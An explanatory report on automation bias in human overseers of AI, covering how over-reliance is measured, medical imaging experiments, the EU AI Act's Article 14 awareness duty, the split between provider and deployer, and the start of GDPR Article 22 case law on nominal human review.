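# Legal duties to guard human overseers of AI against automation bias, and how they are put into practice

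## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation, well before current AI, and have since documented it in medicine, hiring, public administration and national security. It became a legal matter because lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a human overseer, such as a doctor, recruiter or benefits officer, who reviews the system's recommendation and can change it. This safeguard only works if the overseer notices when the system is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

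The EU AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight, and under data protection law, it matters whether a person really took part in a decision. Applying either rule requires telling when an overseer relies too much on a system, which is difficult.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong output, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the system labels a healthy scan as suspicious. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem that the system failed to flag. A widely used definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, attributes both to people using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". According to the *International AI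 Safety Report 2026*, experiments in aviation and in monitoring tasks have produced both kinds of error.

Omissions are probably the harder kind of error to guard against, because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which median reader sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader finds) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. If an office sends its overseers only the cases the system has flagged, they cannot catch omissions.

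Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health-care quality, describes as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. Automation bias also covers overseers who check an output, see evidence against it and follow it anyway. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate phenomena. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a measure that makes people look longer should help against complacency but may do little for someone who has already looked and deferred to the system.

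Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people distrust a system more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in an experiment in which 9,000 people identified aircraft with AI advice. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, people who knew very little about AI tended towards aversion, those with moderate knowledge over-relied on it the most, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A workforce may well contain all three groups, and a warning about over-reliance that helps the second could make the first more averse.

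People's opinions of a system don't reliably show which group they belong to. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Researchers therefore mostly measure behaviour.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Any output that an overseer checks is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts it or rejects it. (Changing an output counts as rejecting it, and a system's silence counts as an output that reads "nothing to report".) That gives four possible outcomes:

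| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | A: correct acceptance | B: under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | C: over-reliance | D: detected error |

Over-reliance is thus the acceptance of a wrong output, and under-reliance the rejection of a right one. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same pair of definitions, and describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. If the letters stand for the number of cases in each cell, the rates are:

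- Detection rate = D / (C + D), the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches.
- Over-reliance rate = C / (C + D), which is 1 minus the detection rate.
- Under-reliance rate = B / (A + B), the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects.
- Override rate = (B + D) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all outputs that the overseer rejects or changes.

The override rate mixes two very different things. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then:

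override rate = *e* × detection rate + (1 − *e*) × under-reliance rate

An overseer can therefore reach a given override rate by catching errors, by throwing out good outputs, or by some combination of the two.

Researchers also use measures that are not in this table. Romeo and Conti found that agreement with incorrect recommendations was the most common measure of automation bias, but some experimenters count how often people switch their answer to match the AI's, and others compute the "weight of advice". For numerical estimates, this is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Both measures capture how much the advice influences people, which is desirable when the advice is right, so they show over-reliance only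 if the results for correct and incorrect advice are separated.

### Why the wrong outputs have to be known

An organisation's logs normally record what the overseer did with each output, but not whether the output was right. They therefore provide the table's column totals, which are enough to calculate the override rate. The other three rates require the row totals, which can be obtained only if someone establishes the correct answers independently of both the system and the overseer.

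In medicine, the correct answer can often be established, because surgery or a panel of specialists can settle the diagnosis. This is much harder in some of the areas where the law requires oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose maker treats a result as unfair if the selection rate for any group falls below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so the output is wrong by the maker's standard. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context and judicial intuition. Nobody can then say for certain whether an overseer who accepts the list has relied too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier add that court judgments have no standard of correctness outside the legal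 procedure itself.

Another obstacle, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out, is that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. The problem is worse with accurate systems. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 reviewed cases contain about ten errors, which is little evidence for judging any reviewer. Experimenters get around both problems by making some outputs wrong on purpose, so they know exactly which ones participants should have rejected.

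### The mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, used this method with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a purported AI system suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings and guiding follow-up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table shows the average share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

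| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. Accuracy dropped by about 60 percentage points among the least experienced and by 37 points among the most experienced when the suggestions were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which is an error of commission. According to Romeo and Conti, errors of omission were similar across the groups.

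When the suggestion was right, the radiologists still chose a different category in roughly 20% of cases, which is their under-reliance rate. The figures in the last column are a lower bound on the detection rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then pick another wrong one.

The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and after a flawless start meant to establish its credibility, it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have misjudged alone. An earlier electrocardiogram experiment with 30 physicians, by Bond and colleagues, makes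 the size of the effect less surprising. According to Romeo and Conti, incorrect automated diagnoses in that experiment cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

### The knee MRI experiment

Unlike the mammography study, a laboratory experiment on knee injuries had every participant work both with and without AI. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 MRI scans for a rupture of the anterior cruciate ligament. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to start with or without the AI's diagnosis. After a 14-day break, the clinicians read the same scans again under the other condition. The AI was a real system that made its own mistakes. The researchers took the correct answer from surgery or, for patients who had no operation, from a panel of three senior specialists.

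With AI assistance, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan. Across 8,000 readings, the AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times. In 132 readings, a clinician who was right without AI gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers counted these cases as automation bias. They made up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with AI assistance.

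This definition is narrower than that of over-reliance because it excludes cases where the AI was wrong and the clinician was wrong both times. The researchers did not blame the AI for these errors, which occurred in about 1.3% of readings. The published proportions give only approximate values for the rates defined above, because clinicians could choose between four answers and a wrong final answer need not have been the AI's. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of all readings, including 6.1% where clinicians still reached the right answer, which gives a detection rate of about 67% and an over-reliance rate of about 33%. Under-reliance was below 1%, and the override rate was just under 7%.

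Some of the 132 cases may simply reflect clinicians changing their minds between two readings. But among scans that a clinician read correctly without AI, the same clinician's AI-assisted reading was wrong in about 24% of cases when the AI was wrong, and in only 0.4% when it was right. Scans that an AI misreads are probably harder for people too, so the gap somewhat overstates the AI's influence, but it is still very large.

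Less specialised clinicians gained the most from the AI but were also the most likely to be misled by it. General orthopaedic doctors improved from 79.0% to 95.5% and sports medicine experts from 96.5% to 98.2%, but the researchers estimated that the general doctors' odds of being swayed by the AI were 4.73 times as high as the experts'. Before the test, the researchers showed all participants examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to trust the system fully, especially when its stated confidence was low. The cases in which the AI misled clinicians still clustered where its confidence was low. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. This complicates any legal duty that relies on awareness, because these clinicians knew that the system made mistakes and still did not recognise its effect on their own judgement.

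The researchers then reused the clinicians' unaided answers to simulate withholding the system's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading cases would have fallen by 41.7% and helpful corrections by 3.2%, but total mistakes would have fallen by only 8.6%. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company and three held a patent on the model.

### Causes, and who controls them

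Not every experiment finds automation bias. Romeo and Conti discuss three sets of studies, on decisions about teachers' contracts, police work and mental health diagnosis, in which people followed the AI when it agreed with what they already believed, rather than deferring to it in general. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study of teachers' contracts, participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Romeo and Conti answer that such results do not account for people who voice reluctance and then follow wrong advice, as Gaube's radiologists did. Both patterns can occur. An overseer who accepts a wrong output out of prejudice needs a different remedy from one who accepts it out of deference, but a log does not show which of the two happened.

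Researchers who have reviewed the evidence attribute automation bias to several causes, and workload is among the better supported. Within workload, how hard an output is to verify seems to matter more than how many tasks a person has at once. People are more likely to skip a check that takes more mental effort.

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier experiments with conflicting results. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people under pressure relied on the system more. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44.4% under high pressure and 45.3% under medium pressure, compared with 31.1% under low pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.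 Most participants failed to correct the errors however much time they had.

People trust a more accurate system more and check it less, so they more easily miss the errors that remain. First impressions also affect how much people rely on a system. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it. Expertise in the subject offers the most consistent protection, though the mammography results show that this protection is far from complete.

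The interface can encourage or discourage checking. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), 93 people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Participants who saw one overall matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were no worse. Participants who checked more thoroughly made better decisions.

Among the causes of automation bias, advice and evidence differ most on accountability. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested that feeling accountable for one's own decisions can reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues, however, found that stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how carefully people checked. The EDPS describes how accountability could even backfire, since overseers may hesitate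 to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. The effect probably depends largely on whether an organisation holds people to account for bad outcomes or for departing from the system's output.

These causes do not all lie in the same hands. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the company that makes a system controls its design, its interface and its instructions, while the organisation that uses it controls workload, training and the working environment. Applied to the causes above, the division looks roughly like this:

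| Cause | What the software maker controls | What the employer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much effort it takes to check an output | Cases per overseer and other duties |
| Time pressure | Any time limits built into the software | Deadlines and targets |
| Apparent reliability | Accuracy claims and the way outputs appear | How managers introduce the system and report its errors |
| Expertise | Instructions and explanations of known weaknesses | Selection and training of overseers |
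| Interface | Layout, level of detail and order of information | Choice of product and settings |
| Accountability | Records of who accepted or changed what | Who answers for errors and for overrides |

Neither the maker nor the employer fully controls whether an overseer is tired or conscientious on a given day. Several rows in the table depend on both parties. If the maker puts the evidence for each output one click away, an overseer with forty seconds per case is still unlikely to open it. If the employer allows ten minutes, the extra time helps little when the software shows only a score.

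## The duty to keep overseers aware in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can be a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. It can also qualify through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum. Laux and Ruschemeier report a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

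The Act divides most duties for these systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a benefits office, uses the system under its authority. Article 14, on human oversight, is addressed to the provider and requires, among other things, that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

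Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names one. The legislative record contains no explanation for the choice. The Commission's first draft of April 2021 already included the reference. A European Parliament opinion cited experiments and called for safety by design and proper training to "overcome such automation bias", but that passage does not appear in the final recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles.

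The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It appears not to have changed the wording of the duty, since the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks no passage of the article as new or amended.

### The wording of the duty

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Four of these are to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The fifth, in point (b), is to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely or over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, though almost every phrase of the provision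 is open to dispute.

On its face, the word **"enabled"** requires the provider to put overseers in a position to stay aware, but not to guarantee what any particular overseer is thinking. A warning in a manual that only the deployer's IT department receives would hardly meet that requirement.

The phrase **"as appropriate and proportionate"** makes the effort required depend on the circumstances, which Article 14(3) lists as the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Providers can cite the phrase to justify doing less, and authorities can cite it to demand more where a wrong output could harm someone's health or livelihood. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that the relevant causes of automation bias will have to be identified case by case, and warn that a fixed list of measures for all systems would miss important parts of the context.

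The phrase "remain aware" in Article 14 describes a lasting state. People check a system less as they come to trust it, so a briefing only on an overseer's first day fits this wording poorly. The Act does not specify how often overseers should be reminded or in what form.

Because Article 14 refers to a "possible tendency", the duty exists even if nobody has shown that users of a particular product over-rely on it. The duty concerns a general tendency rather than any specific mistake, and the text does not specify whose tendency it is. Laux and Ruschemeier take it to mean the overseers' own susceptibility. But an overseer who knows that people in general defer to machines, and considers themselves an exception, could also meet the literal wording. The clinicians interviewed after the knee MRI experiment seem to have seen themselves this way.

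The Act defines automation bias only as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier call this definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified. It seems to cover an overseer who accepts every output without reading it, even if all the outputs happen to be right. It is less clear whether it covers omissions. An overseer who looks no further when a system flags nothing is relying on the system, but a provider could dispute that the absence of a flag is an "output".

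Point (b) applies "in particular" to high-risk systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions made by people, which means it also covers other high-risk systems.

### The provisions around it

Point (b) is one part of a larger arrangement, and most of the disputes about it turn on how the parts fit together.

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically |
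| Article 14(1) | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| Article 14(3) | Provider | Oversight measures match the risks; the provider builds them in, or identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Provider | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, for remote biometric identification | Two people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it |
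| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider that breaches point (b) could be fined under Article 99(4)(a) together with Article 16(a), which obliges providers to meet the high-risk requirements. *Human Oversight*, a compliance reference page from myctrl.tools, lists the penalty as €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

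Article 14(5), the most concrete of the oversight rules, applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The second check helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer working alone would accept a third of all false matches, two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would both accept only one in nine. If the same blurred photograph and on-screen suggestion sway both of them, the figure could stay close to one in three.

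The two-person rule also has gaps. It covers only actions taken on a match, so it does not help people the system fails to recognise. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can do great harm.

### Whether a notice is enough

Point (b) has two main readings. On the first, the provider complies by telling overseers that automation bias exists and what causes it. On the second, the provider complies only if its measures make over-reliance less likely. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt the first, and argue for the second.

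Under the notice reading, a provider of hiring software could comply with a paragraph in the instructions and perhaps a line on the screen. Under the effectiveness reading, the provider would have to find out whether recruiters still accept bad rankings after reading the warning. If they do, the provider might have to change the product, for example by replacing a single overall score with separate scores for each qualification, a change that led participants in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment to check more.

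Laux and Ruschemeier's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 14 explicitly requires human oversight to be effective, so effectiveness is the standard for judging compliance.
2. If nobody assesses whether an awareness measure achieves its goal, the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless.
3. Providers are therefore responsible for enabling awareness effectively, and supplying information is not enough.
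4. The ultimate aim of awareness is to make automation bias occur less often.
5. If awareness alone proves insufficient, Article 14 requires further measures against the bias, which should be proportionate and reflect current research.

The text supports the first premise well, with the qualification that Article 14(1) requires people to be *able* to oversee the system effectively. The article refers to oversight by natural persons during the period of use, and natural persons get tired and come to trust machines that are usually right. They cannot effectively oversee a system that only an unfailingly vigilant reader could keep in check. This answers a provider who might argue that attentive staff could have overseen the system and that the deployer's staff were simply careless.

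Under the opening words of Article 14(4), the list that follows serves to implement paragraphs 1, 2 and 3. This links the specific point about awareness, point (b), to the general standard in paragraph 1. A measure that satisfies point (b) in form but leaves oversight ineffective therefore fails to serve the list's stated purpose.

The second premise is reasonable, but Article 14 contains no express duty to test awareness measures on people. The fourth premise is the weakest. Lawmakers wrote "aware", although they could prescribe a result when they wanted one, as in Article 14(5), which bars any action until two people have confirmed the match. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves call the formulation weak and suggest that it may reflect how unsettled the psychology is. They also criticise the Act for limiting measures against automation bias to raising awareness, which is hard to reconcile with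 their view that it already demands more. In their conclusion, they accept that it is uncertain whether the legislator considered awareness an adequate remedy.

However, the fifth step does not depend on the fourth. Article 14(1) and (3) require effective oversight and measures proportionate to the risk, regardless of point (b). If an interface leads most users to approve wrong outputs, the provider may breach those paragraphs even if every user can define automation bias. The effectiveness reading is therefore more convincing for Article 14 as a whole than for point (b) alone.

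Laux and Ruschemeier go further and suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that the provider has failed. On its own it would be weak evidence, because some over-reliance will remain even when a provider takes every proportionate measure, as it did among the forewarned clinicians in the knee MRI experiment. An authority would also need to show that a better measure was available at a reasonable cost.

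Practitioners already describe the duty differently. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists "Prevention of automation bias" among the things that human oversight must ensure, which goes further than the Act's text. The Commission's own non-binding summary of Article 14 mentions only "awareness of potential over-reliance on AI outputs". No court can have settled what the duty requires, because it does not apply yet, and the final decision will rest with the EU's Court of Justice.

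Because EU law offers no precedent for making people aware of their own biases, Laux and Ruschemeier look to efforts against racial and gender bias in American courts. Proposals there include reminders in the work interface that the decision-maker is fallible, a slower pace, simpler tasks, designs that avoid provoking frustration or anger, and records that may reveal a pattern over time. Only some of these raise awareness. Slowing people down or simplifying their tasks may reduce errors without teaching them about bias, so a provider that took only these steps could satisfy the aim of the effectiveness reading but not the literal wording of point (b).

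### The split between provider and deployer

The Act names automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to European product safety law, which focuses on whoever puts the product on the market. Lawmakers discussed shifting a significant part of the responsibility for oversight to deployers, but the final Article 14 does not reflect this.

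Article 26(2) partly fills the gap. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that what is necessary depends on Article 14. They reason that if lawmakers took automation bias seriously enough to name it, an overseer who has never heard of it is not competent. On this view, which they call plausible but not certain, deployers must also enable awareness of the bias to the extent that they control its causes.

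Article 26(2) could require more than awareness. "Support" can plausibly include enough time per case and enough colleagues to share the work. "Authority" has to mean that overseers can reject an output without fearing for their position, or the hesitation that the EDPS describes would defeat the provision's purpose. The separate AI literacy duty in Article 4 concerns staff knowledge more generally.

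Article 14(3) lets the provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The maker of a diagnostic tool could, for example, specify a maximum number of scans per hour. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a hospital that doubled that number would itself be at fault. But a provider could take the easier option of writing "allow adequate time for review", which leaves the deployer to work out how much time is adequate for a system it did not build.

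According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations as well as its own if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for both designing and staffing the oversight. The Commission also considers that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if its maker's marketing and examples promote those uses.

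### The risk of overcorrection

A provider that considers only point (b) has a reason to make overseers distrust the system. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that warns the overseer that its output may be unreliable. Such warnings create another bias if they lead people to systematically reject good outputs.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a system produces 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones. A permanent warning raises the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch from 60% to 80%, so they catch 10 more. It also raises the share of correct outputs that they reject from 1% to 5%, so they reject 38 more. The warning is worth having only if accepting a wrong output does at least 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true where accepting a wrong output means missing a tumour and rejecting a correct one means a second scan. It is less obvious where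 overseers might reject a correct decision to grant someone a benefit.

Overcorrection harms the deployer and the people whom the decisions affect, while any fine for breaching Article 14 falls on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider could instead anticipate both kinds of mistake and design the system to minimise the expected harm from error, but they think this would exceed what point (b) requires. In possible defence of the Act's one-sidedness, they suggest that lawmakers may have preferred some human error to handing decisions over to machines.

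The rest of Article 14 is less one-sided than point (b). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations, and to interpret its output correctly. Article 14(2) requires oversight to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a doctor who dismisses a correct cancer warning also puts a patient's health at risk. A provider would have trouble reconciling these provisions with an interface that fills the screen with doubts about a reliable system.

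### Systems outside the high-risk category

Article 14 protects only the overseers of high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) excludes some systems from that category. A system used for one of the purposes in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The provider makes this assessment before the system reaches the market, and no authority has to approve it in advance.

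Laux and Ruschemeier focus on the exemption in Article 6(3)(c), which covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". An example would be software that compares a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's earlier marking and flags unusual ones. The teacher has already decided the grades and will review them before changing any. But if the teacher tends to defer to the software whenever it flags a grade, the software is influencing the assessment and the review is a formality. The exemption therefore relies on the careful human review that automation bias undermines. It also sets no standard for the reviewer's role, and once a provider has used it, the duty in point (b) no longer applies.

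Article 6(3) limits this gap by keeping systems that profile people in the high-risk category, which should cover much of the software used in hiring and credit. Providers also have to register the systems they exempt. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the final Omnibus kept it with lighter formalities. Registration lets an authority see which providers have used the exemption, but not how people behave when using the software.

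Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to address point (b) in the self-assessment, so that nobody could claim the exemption without first considering over-reliance. They leave open whether this would be enough. *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary of the Commission's draft by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists human involvement and the Article 6(3) filter among the subjects the guidelines clarify.

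### How an authority could prove a breach

What an authority has to prove depends on whether Article 14 requires only a notice about automation bias or measures that actually keep overseers aware of it. If a notice is enough, the authority can check the instructions for use. If the measures have to work, it needs evidence of how overseers behave, which may be hard to get. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes awareness of automation bias in a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

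The most direct evidence of over-reliance would be a wrong output that an overseer approved, but one such case shows little, because the overseer may have considered the output properly and still been mistaken. Even a run of decisions can leave wide uncertainty. If a system is wrong in ten of 1,000 cases and an overseer misses five of those errors, a 95% confidence interval for the true over-reliance rate runs from about 24% to 76%, which is consistent with either a fairly careful overseer or a very careless one.

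An authority also has to know which outputs were wrong. The Act makes this a little easier by requiring providers to document the expected accuracy, including for specific groups of people. A deployer can compare the system's performance with these figures. But oversight under Article 14 also has to protect fundamental rights, and the hiring example in Laux and Ruschemeier's paper shows that a provider's statistical threshold does not determine whether a selection is legally fair.

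An authority could in principle recreate the working conditions and run an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive after the event. Standardised tests might one day lower the cost, but Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Implicit Association Test, a measure of unconscious bias, as a caution. Psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, which reduces its value as evidence.

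Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only viable way to prove automation bias for now. A psychologist could examine what overseers learned about automation bias, how the interface presented outputs and how much work each person had, and could check time stamps in the records for signs of inattention. Experts may disagree about such evidence. In earlier cases involving scientific uncertainty, the Court of Justice considered experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

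Time stamps that show fast work do not on their own prove that an overseer neglected the task. In the knee MRI experiment, clinicians with AI assistance worked about a third faster and were also more accurate. Approvals given faster than anyone could have read the file are much stronger evidence of neglect, as are records showing that the overseer never opened the documents behind a recommendation.

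Article 12 may not guarantee records of how overseers review cases. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the *system* was functioning. The draft's general purposes for logging include spotting risks, monitoring products after sale and helping deployers follow the system's operation. Its table of contents mentions the people involved in a review only under remote biometric identification. A log could satisfy these purposes without showing how long an overseer spent on a case or what they looked at. Deployers that want to prove their oversight works will probably have to record more than the minimum.

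Even good evidence of over-reliance does not show who is to blame, because the provider can point to the deployer's caseloads and the deployer can point to the provider's interface. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how to separate a breach of Article 14(4)(b) from one of Article 26(2). An authority would have an easier case against a party that took no measures, or that never checked whether its measures had any effect.

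### The position in December 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. The rules for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

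Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

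Official guidance on Article 14 is also missing. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk and are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In the draft, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers, but it appears not to have published any on Article 14 by early December. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has issued its own practical recommendations.

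Article 27 requires certain deployers of Annex III systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system, and to describe in it how they will implement human oversight. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, which could give the authority an early view of how deployers understand their role. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

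The most detailed official treatment of automation bias so far is in a draft standard. European standards bodies planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1. By May 2026 that document covered only logging, and human oversight had moved to a new Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The English edition published by DIN, the German standards body, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a clause on "Automation bias and human factors" with two parts, "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". DIN took comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

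The second heading matters to the dispute over notices, because a provider that only had to issue a warning would have nothing to test. Laux and Ruschemeier had expected standards bodies to be reluctant to require an experiment in every oversight arrangement. Testing the product before sale would demand less, but could miss the effects of a particular deployer's workload. It is unclear from the heading alone whether testing is compulsory or what result would count as a pass. Both parts are short in any case, since they and the next clause all begin on page 21 of a document of about 29 pages.

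Other headings in the draft relate to problems with the duty described above. The draft sets conditions for measures that providers leave to deployers and includes "Limitations on residual risk", which may restrict how much a provider can hand over. For remote biometric identification, it covers mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other or of the system. The draft still covers oversight mainly from the provider's side. On its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, the British standards body BSI describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

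The text can still change, and it will not create a presumption of compliance until the final version appears in the Official Journal. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the part on logging, which would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months to apply it.

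## How courts judged nominal human review of drivers and borrowers

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet, but courts have been assessing human review under data protection law for several years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". To avoid this restriction, a company usually argues that an employee made the final decision. The court or authority then has to determine whether the employee really made it.

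### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability or performance at work.

Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

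Human review can therefore keep a decision outside Article 22 if someone properly considers the case before the decision takes effect. If a person only hears complaints afterwards, the decision remains automated, and that review is one of the safeguards for it.

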